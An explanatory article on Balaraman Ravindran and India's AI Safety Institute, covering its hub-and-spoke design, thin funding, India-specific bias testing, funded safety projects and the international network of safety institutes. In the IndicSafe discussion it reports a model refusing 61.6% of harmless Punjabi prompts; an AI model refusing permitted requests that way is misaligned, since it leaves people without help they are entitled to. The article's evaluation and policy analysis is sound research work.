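# Balaraman Ravindran on the IndiaAI Safety Institute and India's approach to AI safety research

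## The IndiaAI Safety Institute, its hub-and-spoke design and Ravindran's part in it

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI systems for risks, develop ways to measure those risks and advise government. The Indian government announced its own, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, on 30 January 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has run since March 2024. In its hub-and-spoke design, a small central office assigns work to partner organisations such as universities and companies. Nearly two years on, it is hard to tell how much of the institute exists beyond the announcement and a set of research grants.

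Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in Chennai, has no publicly known post at the institute. He matters to it because of the committees he has led. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview for the think tank Carnegie India, lists his roles. He heads the Department of Data Science and AI at IIT Madras and founded its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). He led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, and he chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He has since joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran*, he researches reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, and geometric deep learning.

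Ravindran's seat on MeitY's Technology and Policy Expert Committee also bears directly on the institute. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin for privacy professionals, reported his membership. The ministry's secretary chairs the committee, whose job is to provide technical and strategic advice.

Ravindran holds so many posts that it is easy to attribute to him more than he has said. A committee wrote the governance guidelines, which the ministry published, and the government set the institute's mandate. The source for his personal view of what AI safety institutes are for is a colleague's short summary of one talk. He does not bring up the institute in the June 2026 interview, although it is long and mostly about safety.

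### What such institutes do, and the Indian debate of 2024

Britain announced the first AI safety institute after the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and several governments followed within a year. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes their work as testing models for risk and developing the science of measuring it. The institutes vary a good deal in form, and *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) compares three of them. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce and operated like a startup inside the state, with flexible staffing. The American one sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which brought more than 280 organisations into a consortium to develop guidelines and standards. Singapore gave the task to its existing Digital Trust Centre.

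Researchers at Carnegie India were discussing an Indian AI safety institute by mid-2024. In June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) examined the need for one in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. In September, Chaudhuri (2024) reported in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society, who were split on the idea. Supporters thought an Indian institute could help international cooperation, encourage other developing countries to set up their own, and give the government testing skills it might lack. Sceptics asked whether it would become another regulatory bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries, and whether India was considering it only because Western governments wanted it to.

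Chaudhuri attributed much of the scepticism to a belief that the foreign institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. The examples in the same essay don't fit that belief well: a directorate inside the British government, an American body focused on standards and a centre at a Singaporean research university. Setting standards comes closest to making rules, but it is quite different from issuing licences or fines.

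By October the government was taking steps towards an institute. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, cited reports that it would develop standards, identify risks, exchange information with other countries and build toolkits for Indian industry to evaluate its systems. In December Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of parliament), asked the ministry whether it envisaged the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and whether it had decided how to select members. MeitY's written reply of 20 December, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question. It covered computing capacity, fellowships and data laboratories at length, but on the institute the ministry disclosed only that it had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies about the framework, scope and operating model.

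Ravindran gave his view during this period, in a talk at a conference of the Mozilla Responsible Computing Challenge. Kumar, a policy analyst at his centre, wrote up the talk in *Responsible Computing* and described the Indian consultations as still under way, which puts the account before the launch. According to Kumar, Ravindran suggested that AI safety institutes act as hubs of knowledge, give research some direction, and offer policy advice to governments and regulators. Kumar's one-sentence paraphrase concerns such institutes in general.

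Other parts of the talk suggest why he might want such a body. One key point was the gap between technical experts and policymakers. Kumar's example is a government advisory that required watermarks on AI-generated content. Many AI experts said it would not work well, and the government withdrew it within days. An institute that advised ministries before they published such advisories would presumably have caught the problem. The talk also compared an AI model to the engine of a car, which needs brakes and airbags to be safe. For AI, the equivalents include output filters, evaluation after release, ways for users to report problems, and suitable standards and laws. If that is right, an institute that only tested models before release would cover a fairly small part of the work.

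### From the announcement to the call for partners

The minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at an event that focused on other AI initiatives. The institute takes up one paragraph of MeitY's press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), which is mostly about the prices at which ten companies had offered to rent out AI chips. The release also covers a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models and the selection of 18 AI applications for funding. The institute was to come under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds the IndiaAI Mission's safety projects, and to carry out research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The Mission would "incubate" it, and research institutions and private companies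 would join the hub and take up projects under the pillar.

The same paragraph mentions eight responsible-AI projects that the Mission had selected. All eight already appear in the ministry's reply to O'Brien six weeks earlier, so they came before the institute and are little evidence of whether it is working.

The fullest description of the design is the call for partners that IndiaAI, the division that carries out the Mission, published on 9 May 2025. On paper the arrangement works like this:

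1. An organisation applies to become a partner. Universities, research bodies, companies, trusts, startups and government agencies are all eligible, provided they can show technical expertise in AI and have the necessary infrastructure. Each may submit one proposal, and IndiaAI encourages joint applications if the applicants divide the roles clearly.
2. In its application the organisation indicates the areas where it could help.
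3. If IndiaAI selects it, the organisation sets up a dedicated IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, a team on its own premises or at least under its own roof administratively, to do the institute's work there.
4. The institute divides the work among the partners, according to their expertise and what they offered, "among other things". It can change a partner's scope later as needs change.

A hypothetical university with a strong speech laboratory might offer to build tests for voice assistants in several Indian languages. The hub would assign that task to the university's cell and could move the team to voice-cloning fraud a year later. IndiaAI calls the cells the institute's "decentralised capacity", which seems to mean that most of the technical staff would work for the partners. Neither the press release nor the call names a director for the hub or gives the number of staff. Applicants had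 to send questions to a ministry email account set up for a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, a different initiative.

The institute's mandate is to drive research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and measurement systems that reduce AI risks. It is also to write frameworks, guidelines and protocols for AI governance in India, run training and awareness programmes, and strengthen the country's preparedness for the next generation of AI systems.

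IndiaAI extended its original deadline of 9 June 2025 to 9 July. There appears to be no public list of selected partners and no announcement that IndiaAI chose any.

This makes it hard to establish whether IIT Madras hosts a cell, though it would be an obvious candidate. CeRAI's website lists a page called *AISI (AI Safety Institute)* with the centre's advisory work, but the page has no text below its heading. IIT Madras is also IIT Jodhpur's partner in Saakshya, a deepfake-detection project. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, named Saakshya as one of five winners of the pillar's second funding round. An institution can hold such a project grant without being a partner of the institute. CeRAI and the IndiaAI Mission also organised a safety conclave in Chennai that December, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI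 Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). These links suggest a close working relationship between Ravindran's centre and the Mission, but they do not establish that there is a cell.

### Ravindran's view and the official mandate

Ravindran's three functions only partly overlap with the institute's mandate. Guiding research is close to the first part, although the government also wants the institute to produce tools itself. A knowledge hub could well run the training programmes and collect the guidelines. None of the four parts mentions advising ministries or regulators, and the nearest is writing governance frameworks. Sahiba had argued in October 2024 that the institute should not only test systems and set standards but also help policymakers and companies understand the social and technical risks, a role the government has left implicit at best.

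Ravindran's list, as Kumar reports it, does not include testing, and the mandate covers benchmarks and measurement systems without assigning anyone to test particular models before or after release. The institute will probably run the benchmarks it develops on something, and one sentence about a talk is weak evidence of what Ravindran would leave out. Still, testing is usually what defines an AI safety institute, and someone who read only the official text would take the Indian one for a research and guidance programme.

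A third view of the institute comes from the committee Ravindran chaired. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY, 2025) discuss the institute in the part on institutions, alongside a proposed AI Governance Group, and cover policy and regulation in a separate part. A February 2026 Press Information Bureau explainer lists the institute, the governance group and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee as the framework's new institutions. Placing the institute under institutions fits a body that supplies expertise and leaves rule-making to others, which is the kind of body Ravindran had suggested. Because the guidelines were a committee's work, their wording cannot be credited to him alone.

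Commentators often call India's approach "techno-legal", meaning that engineers build legal requirements into the technology itself. In the 2026 interview, Ravindran told Singh that this is only one part of the guidelines, because "the technology is not there yet", and that India therefore also has to think about self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting. He was talking about the guidelines, but his remark also bears on the institute's research role. If the technology is missing, someone has to develop it, and the first part of the institute's mandate gives it much of that job.

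Part of the advisory function has moved elsewhere. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body that coordinates AI policy across ministries and appears to take over the role planned for the governance group. MeitY set up the expert committee alongside it. Ravindran therefore has an official role outside the institute from which to advise on AI policy. Published sources don't yet show whether the committee will pass the institute's findings on to ministers or make an advisory institute seem unnecessary.

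### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The main argument for the hub-and-spoke design is that India already has the researchers. Its institutes of technology have AI laboratories, and the first round of safety projects included several of them, along with a private university, a company and a civic-data group. A hub that borrows their researchers can start without a long recruitment drive and reassign work when the technology changes. Sahiba favoured the model because it could broaden representation. She argued that the spokes should include startups, large companies, universities, civil society organisations and government bodies, so that the resulting standards would suit the sectors that had to use them. The call of May 2025 covers most of what she proposed. It does not name civil society among the stakeholders, although a non-profit constituted as a trust could apply.

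Chaudhuri's proposal was looser and did not require the new body to be called an institute. It could be based at a leading technology university or a hub for social-impact projects, connect existing communities of innovators, and offer laboratories and cheap computing power to technologists from Kenya or Germany working on farming, water or health. Regulation would stay with the ministries. The official design also relies on a network and on universities, but it seems to lack the shared physical workplace that Chaudhuri had in mind for people from different organisations.

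Sahiba made the model conditional on the institute being well funded and having first-rate researchers who continuously track new harms. The funding does not look adequate. In March 2026 the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) set out the ministry's five-year allocations for the Mission. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets ₹20.46 crore, or about ₹205 million, out of ₹10,371.92 crore. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the total, and a fifth of what the Mission sets aside for overheads and contingencies. It comes to about ₹41 million a year, which must also cover the pillar's research projects. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) puts the cost of a single AI centre of excellence, at IIT Madras, at ₹500 crore. The institute may have other sources of money, and partners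 will provide their own buildings and salaries, but on these figures the hub seems unlikely to be able to employ more than a handful of specialists.

A second weakness is the institute's lack of authority, at least for anyone who expects it to protect the public directly. IndiaAI makes it responsible for ensuring that AI in India is safe, secure, inclusive and trustworthy, and for protecting citizens "from any harm from the use of AI". Yet the call mentions no power to demand access to a model, to see a company's internal test results or to have a fault corrected. This may be acceptable by Ravindran's standard, since an adviser does not need enforcement powers, and Chaudhuri wanted safety work kept away from regulation. But the institute's responsibilities exceed its means, and an adviser should probably promise less.

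Responsibility for the work is also divided. A researcher in a cell would be employed by a university or company but take assignments from the institute. The institute belongs to a pillar of a Mission that a division of the Digital India Corporation carries out under MeitY. The published documents do not make clear who would resolve the problem if two cells reached different conclusions about the same system, or if one missed a serious flaw. Companies can also be partners, and the eligibility list does not exclude those that build AI systems, so a firm could in principle help write tests for products like its own. The detailed terms for partners may deal with this, and a competent hub could manage it by keeping developers away from the tests that affect them, but it would need the budget to hire staff for that.

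So far, the evidence suggests that the institute lacks the capacity to do what the government has assigned to it. The sceptics Chaudhuri heard in 2024 had feared the opposite problem, another overbearing bureaucracy.

### How far the institute exists

Official statements conflict, partly over whether the institute already exists. IndiaAI wrote in May 2025 that it "has been established". Lokmat Times reported that the government said the same in a written reply, and New India Samachar described the institute in March 2026 as already at work, with stakeholders connected through the hub and spokes. But in July 2025, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* presented the same call for partners as a step "to set up" the institute.

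The most telling remark came on 7 October 2026, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, spoke at the India Mobile Congress in New Delhi. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he said there were 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, with more to come "following the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute". The quoted words are the reporter's, and they most naturally mean that the institute had not yet been formally constituted, though they could just about mean that it had. The headline of the Hindustan Times opinion piece, published six days earlier, also presupposes that India still had no institute.

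New India Samachar's account is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was out of date when it appeared. The magazine counted eight projects under way and described others, on subjects such as watermarking and deepfake detection, as still under evaluation. The government had announced the five winners of that second round five months earlier, which brings the total to Shrivastava's figure of 13. The magazine's passage probably repeats older official copy.

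By October 2026 the institute had a name, a mandate and a place in the governance guidelines, along with a set of projects under the same pillar, but it seems not to have been a formally constituted organisation. Some partners may have been working for it informally, in which case calling it "established" would be generous but not false. Among its sister bodies, by contrast, the AI Governance and Economic Group has a date of constitution, and the expert committee has a chair and publicly named members.

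A law could eventually give the institute a firmer basis. In April 2026, according to Khaitan & Co, the government still preferred to coordinate AI policy without a dedicated statute. By August, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* was discussing a proposed AI law and listed responsibility and safety among the unresolved legal questions. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation for regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper did not appear in that time, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. Any legal basis for the institute that depends on this process will also be delayed.

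## India-specific risks and the tools to test for them

An India-specific risk is a harm that depends on conditions in India and that a test designed for another country would probably miss. The government wants the IndiaAI Safety Institute to build Indian tests, which makes sense only if AI causes such harms. People use the term for three different problems.

India-specific risks usually involve harm along Indian social lines, such as a model treating people worse because of their caste, religion, region or mother tongue. Foreign bias tests seldom include caste. One interviewee in a story carried by Eco-Business said that a chatbot asked to name 20 Indian doctors and professors will generally suggest Hindu dominant-caste surnames.

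Models may also work worse in Indian languages. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) describes systems that often use masculine verb forms when translating women's speech from English into Hindi, Marathi or Gujarati. English verbs don't mark gender, so testing in English can't reveal this mistake.

The remaining problem is the use of AI where services and data are limited. A wrong answer about a child's fever does more damage if the nearest clinic is far away and the parent has no easy way to check it, even though the model may be no worse there than elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* summarises a talk on ASTRA, a database of Indian AI risks. The speaker named poor connectivity and very rapid mass adoption among the conditions that standard risk lists leave out. In their magazine column *AI models for India*,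 Ravindran and Narayanan add the large informal workforce and uneven digital literacy.

### Ravindran's case for local tests

Ravindran has said more in his own name about fairness than about the institute. In *All's not fair with AI* (2023), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, he began by explaining that machine learning works by generalising about which people are similar. A system may harmlessly guess that two colleagues of the same age who like the same author will like the same new book, but it is a problem if the system guesses that people of one ethnicity will only like a certain kind of food. In India, he said, much of the bias is "not codified" but implicit, with no legal definition to test against. The article adds, apparently paraphrasing him, that ideas of what is problematic can change from state to state and even district to district.

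Fairness also varies by sector. According to the talk that Kumar summarised, designers of a health system should take gender into account, but gender may not be important in a system that grants loans on credit scores, so standards have to be specific to each sector. The talk also contrasted the United States, which might focus on race, with India, which has to think about caste, religion and language as well.

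The argument is that somebody has to decide which differences between people should affect a result. The right answer depends on the place and the sector, so anyone who uses a foreign test also adopts its designers' answer. This seems right, although the loan example is easy to misread. Even if gender shouldn't affect a loan, a test has to vary gender to find out whether it does.

In their column, Ravindran and Narayanan argue that translating English datasets into Indian languages is an inadequate way to make tests, because translation loses the nuances of native speech. They also want systems to handle regional dialects and accents. Tamil illustrates the difficulty, since the word for "book" changes its ending depending on whether the book is the subject, the object or the owner of something.

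The talk's image of a car engine that needs brakes and airbags suggests that testers should evaluate the whole system, not just the model. In the slide deck *AI Deployment Trials*, Ravindran uses the term "deployment gap" for the difference between how well a system performs in development or testing and how well it performs in the real world. He proposes evaluating systems under the conditions in which people will use them. A benchmark score for the model alone could mislead a bank about the risk to its applicants. A prejudiced model would do little damage if the bank hid applicants' surnames from it, while a good model could still produce bad results if it relied on speech recognition that misheard a rural dialect.

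Several recent tools for Indian conditions work alongside a model without changing it. The IIT Indore tool corrects verb forms after translation. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a separate guard model that intercepts unsafe content in Indian languages. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) intervenes while a model is generating text, and reports less caste bias in several models. Testing only the underlying model would miss these improvements and any new errors the tools introduce.

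### Do models fail the same way everywhere?

One objection is that most AI failures are not specific to India. Models invent facts and help fraudsters in other countries too, and Ravindran's talk mentioned made-up facts and deepfakes among the things that go wrong. If most of the risk is common to all countries, India could use foreign tests and spend its small safety budget on a few additions.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) offers some support for this. All five models tested refused every unsafe request in every Indian language tried, but their scores varied widely on scenarios about India's public digital systems: Aadhaar (the national biometric identity number), UPI (instant payments) and DigiLocker (official documents). Gemma 2 27B and the Indian model Sarvam-M scored 100%, Qwen 2.5 32B 60%, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and DeepSeek-R1 14B 20%. Every score is a multiple of 20, so there may have been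 as few as five scenarios, and the ranking deserves little weight. Still, a test designed abroad would be unlikely to include questions about Aadhaar.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, found far more variation between languages. Their team wrote 500 prompts in English, a quarter of them harmless and the rest on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered all 6,000 prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. For the same prompt and model, the labels matched in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

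That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because requiring 12 identical labels is a demanding standard. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A refusal in Hindi and a safe answer in Tamil also count as a mismatch, though neither is harmful. And GPT-4o, which assigned the labels, agreed with human annotators only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the variation probably comes from its labeling errors.

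The differences between models were larger. GPT-4o labelled 1% of Grok-3's answers and 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe, compared with 45.5% for Mistral-7B and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, two small, older models. Mistral-7B also refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. The better models in that comparison are no longer new, so the language problem will probably keep shrinking for people who use the best systems.

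Many Indians may not use the best systems, though. In November 2026, Ravindran's centre and school published a white paper on "frugal AI". According to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026), it calls for smaller, specialised, multilingual systems that need less computing power, energy and money. Ravindran and Narayanan had also argued for small models, partly because developers can control them more easily, but conceded that they often lack the nuanced understanding of larger ones. If India relies on small models, it will need more language testing than a country that buys the strongest ones.

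The objection is right about much of model behaviour, and increasingly so. It is much weaker for caste, Indian public systems and the conditions of use. India could reasonably take general tests from abroad and build only the remaining tests itself, and nothing Ravindran has said rules that out.

### A worked example: one surname, two languages

A simple paired test separates prejudice from poor language ability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

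Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen requests for small loans. A tester writes 500 requests and makes two versions of each, with the same income, repayment history, amount and purpose. Only the surname differs. One surname signals a dominant caste, and the other signals that the applicant is Dalit, from the castes that others once treated as "untouchable". Native speakers then write natural Hindi versions of these 1,000 requests, and the model decides on all 2,000.

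| Language | Approved, dominant-caste surname | Approved, Dalit surname | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 350 of 500 (70%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 2 points |
| Hindi | 330 of 500 (66%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 10 points |

The caste gap is 2 percentage points in English and 10 in Hindi. Applicants with dominant-caste surnames lose 4 points when they write in Hindi, and Dalit applicants lose 12. A tester who worked only in English would have reported the 2-point gap and probably passed the system.

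To see whether chance could explain the gaps, the tester looks at the pairs in which the model approved one version and rejected the other. If there are 50 such pairs in English, and 30 favour the dominant-caste surname and 20 the Dalit one, chance could easily have produced the split. If there are 80 in Hindi, and they split 65 to 15 in the same direction, chance would almost never produce that result.

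The pass mark also matters. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. In the Hindi test the ratio is 56 to 66, or about 85%, so the system would pass. A bank that translated the test carefully but used this American threshold would still approve a model that turned down dozens of people because of their names. Sector-specific definitions of the kind Ravindran discusses should catch this problem.

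Surnames are also an imperfect signal of caste. Many people in Tamil Nadu use an initial instead of a caste surname, so a tester there would need a different cue. The test also covers only the model's decisions, and a loan officer might correct some of them or make them worse.

A real study, *Sima AIunty* (2026), used much the same method on marriage. It varied caste and income in matrimonial profiles and had several language models judge them. The models rated same-caste matches highest, gave lower ratings as the distance between castes grew, and penalised Dalit candidates further. Matchmaking differs from lending, and a model might be imitating families' likely preferences. But the result shows that models can pick up caste from a profile and rank people by it.

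### The 13 funded projects

MeitY listed the first eight of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar's 13 projects in January 2025 and named the other five on 7 October 2025 in *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). A committee helped choose those five from over 400 proposals.

| Round | Team | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IIT Jodhpur | Making generative models "unlearn" selected material |
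| 1 | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and methods to reduce bias in training |
| 1 | NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in medical AI |
| 1 | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security in crowds |
| 1 | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Privacy-preserving learning that withstands attacks |
| 1 | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Certifying the fairness of AI systems |
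| 1 | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with citizens |
| 1 | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, a governance test for language models |
| 2 | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a deepfake detector |
| 2 | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | AI Vishleshak, for deepfakes and forged signatures |
| 2 | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting fake voices in real time |
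| 2 | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in language models for farming |
| 2 | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a tool for attacking generative AI to find weaknesses |

The fairness certification project comes closest to what Ravindran has argued for. The team plans to assess the risk of bias, work out the metrics, and then test the system, all for the Indian context. If the metrics differ by sector, the certification would be close to the kind of standard he has asked for.

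Through ParakhAI, Civic Data Labs wants citizens to contribute local knowledge by helping design and audit systems that make decisions about people. This could help identify bias that has no legal definition, because the people affected may recognise it when an engineer would not.

The farming project is the only second-round winner whose title mentions a benchmark. Its results are to be digital public goods, so others could presumably reuse them. A tester could ask a chatbot the same question about credit or seed twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and compare the advice. Karya has related experience from working with Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project on Samiksha. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes Samiksha as a bottom-up way to evaluate how generative AI performs in India.

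Track-LLM focuses on how language models are used after release. The team intends to find what existing governance tests miss about the specific tasks people use them for, which is close to Ravindran's deployment gap.

The ministry's two announcements describe the projects' aims but give no results. The projects, as described, only loosely fit the case for India-specific testing. None of the titles or descriptions mentions caste, religion or an Indian language, and only the fairness certification entry mentions the Indian context. Three of the five second-round awards went to deepfake detection. Deepfakes are a serious problem in India, but other countries are working on them too.

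### Vatsa's charge and the published datasets

On 7 October 2026, exactly a year after the second-round awards, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He also said that no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard. Vatsa's institute leads two of the 13 projects.

Taken literally, the charge is wrong if bias counts as a safety matter. *IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Ravindran's own centre that he co-wrote, is a counterexample. It presents 2,575 sentences about caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, of which 1,390 express a stereotype and 1,185 contradict one. The team had three language models write variations of sentences from IndiBias, an earlier Indian dataset. Language experts then removed poor sentences,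 and social scientists checked the rest.

The method works as follows:

1. The researchers train an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. An ordinary encoder treats "the Brahmin family lived in a mansion" and "the Dalit family lived in a mansion" as nearly the same, since only one word differs. Theirs learns to place stereotypes near each other and far from sentences that contradict them.
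2. They ask the language model under test to fill in a blank, as in "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion".
3. The encoder classifies the completed sentence by whether it lies closer to a known stereotype or to its opposite.
4. If *p* is the share of stereotypical completions, the bias score is 200 × |*p* − 0.5|. An even split scores 0, and a model that gives the stereotype 75% of the time scores 50.

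Santhosh G S and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All showed some bias, with overall scores ranging from 11.2 for Gemma-3-1B to 24.3 for Mistral-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Model size did not predict the score. Bias was worst on disability for most models and generally mildest on religion. The researchers attribute the milder religious bias to developers' attention to religion worldwide.

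The encoder may also explain the religion scores. It had most trouble telling stereotypes from their opposites in that category, and an encoder that is partly guessing will push *p* towards 0.5 and the score towards zero. The disability scores look fragile as well. Six of the seven values of *p* are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of about 24 sentences, so a handful of completions would separate the best model from the worst. The finding that all seven models leaned towards the stereotype is more informative than the differences between them. Some numbers also differ between the paper's text and its results table. Phi-3.5-mini's disability score, for example, is 35.1 in one and 50.0 in the other. IndiCASA is a useful research dataset, but a regulator shouldn't rank products with it yet. Its examples are in English, so it also can't detect the language gap in the loan example.

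Other work from IIT Madras also counts against Vatsa. The Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, which Ravindran heads, lists *FairI Tales* (2025) among its outputs. The paper introduced the open benchmark INDIC-BIAS and found evidence that Indian identity groups face both allocative harm, where people lose out on something like a job or a loan, and representational harm, where a model demeans or stereotypes them. The models remained biased even when asked to give reasons for their decisions.

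Two months before Vatsa spoke, the IIT Madras laboratory AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched an evaluation platform called Voice of India. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) lists safety, speech, documents in Indian scripts and legal reasoning among the areas the platform covers. A launch announcement is weak evidence of quality, but the platform's existence seems to contradict the claim that there is "not a single" benchmark. IndicSafe doesn't help India's case, because both its authors work for Oracle in the United States.

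Vatsa's complaint about use is harder to answer. Santhosh G S and colleagues ran IndiCASA themselves on models that others had already released. Geetha Raju, a policy analyst at CeRAI, told The Interview World that the centre measures bias but does not directly fix it, since that responsibility lies mainly with the companies that create the models. A published dataset changes very little unless those companies run the tests before release, or a bank or ministry requires a result before it buys. A working safety institute could press for both, but the IndiaAI Safety Institute does not appear to have published a benchmark of its own.

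## Cooperation with other countries' institutes and with the Global South

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. India announced its own institute ten weeks later and has not joined the network. Ravindran has said little about it. His international work has been in a summit working group, which produced two voluntary documents, and in a loose network of researchers in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

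### The network of state institutes

The nine countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on advanced AI, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members wrote that the work "may include" joint testing, and they qualified all four priorities with phrases such as "as appropriate".

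Joint testing is useful because a model's score depends on the test conditions. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same hacking tasks. One allows a single attempt at each task, while the other allows ten and lets the model run code. The second institute will probably rate the model as much more dangerous. If they run the test together, they can see how their methods differ and agree on a single method.

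The network's main purpose is now to agree on methods. Its members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary from the British member, describes the document as advice for outside evaluators. The document covers how to choose benchmarks that fit a test's aim, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep proper logs. The members plan to look at AI agents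 next, which carry out tasks with some independence.

The official pages from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all list the same ten members and mention no observers, so on the public record India is not part of the group. There may well be informal contact. The agenda for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), held at IIT Madras in December 2025, listed a panellist from the British institute, though the panel was still provisional.

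India's absence is most likely due to its institute's unsettled status, but this can't be the whole explanation. The network's founders included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so India could presumably have sent an office of the ministry.

India loses less than one might expect by staying outside the network, because much of the network's work is public. The French member has published advice for evaluators with few resources, which is to identify first the decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. That would suit an Indian hub with very little money. The Singaporean member has written about testing whole AI systems and not only models, which is close to Ravindran's own argument about deployment. The British institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes already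 use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Inspect India Evals is presumably named after this software.

India has no say in what the members decide to measure. The Hindustan Times opinion piece of October 2026 warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers. Similarly, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), which the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, made at the United Nations, called for developing countries to take a substantive part in setting standards and evaluation frameworks. If the members' advice on agents assumes English-speaking users with bank cards, India will be able to read it but will have had no chance to change it.

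### Ravindran's one remark about the network

Ravindran spoke about the network of AI safety institutes at the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "I can't even say global network of safety institutes anymore, can I?" he joked, referring to the institutes' network's change of name. He wanted the new research group to be one node in that network and to represent "unheard voices" there. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has the transcript.

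Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, had just said that he thought Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South, presumably not counting Singapore because it is rich. Ravindran agreed that Kenya was the exception and added, "and of course India, I presume". It isn't clear whether he presumed that India had an institute or that it took part in the network. It would be odd for him to be unsure of either, since the ministry had published his committee's guidelines, which include the institute, three months earlier. An offhand remark in a hurried session shouldn't carry much weight, but it fits the other evidence that the institute barely existed. He did not say whether India should join.

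### The summit working group and the Trusted AI Commons

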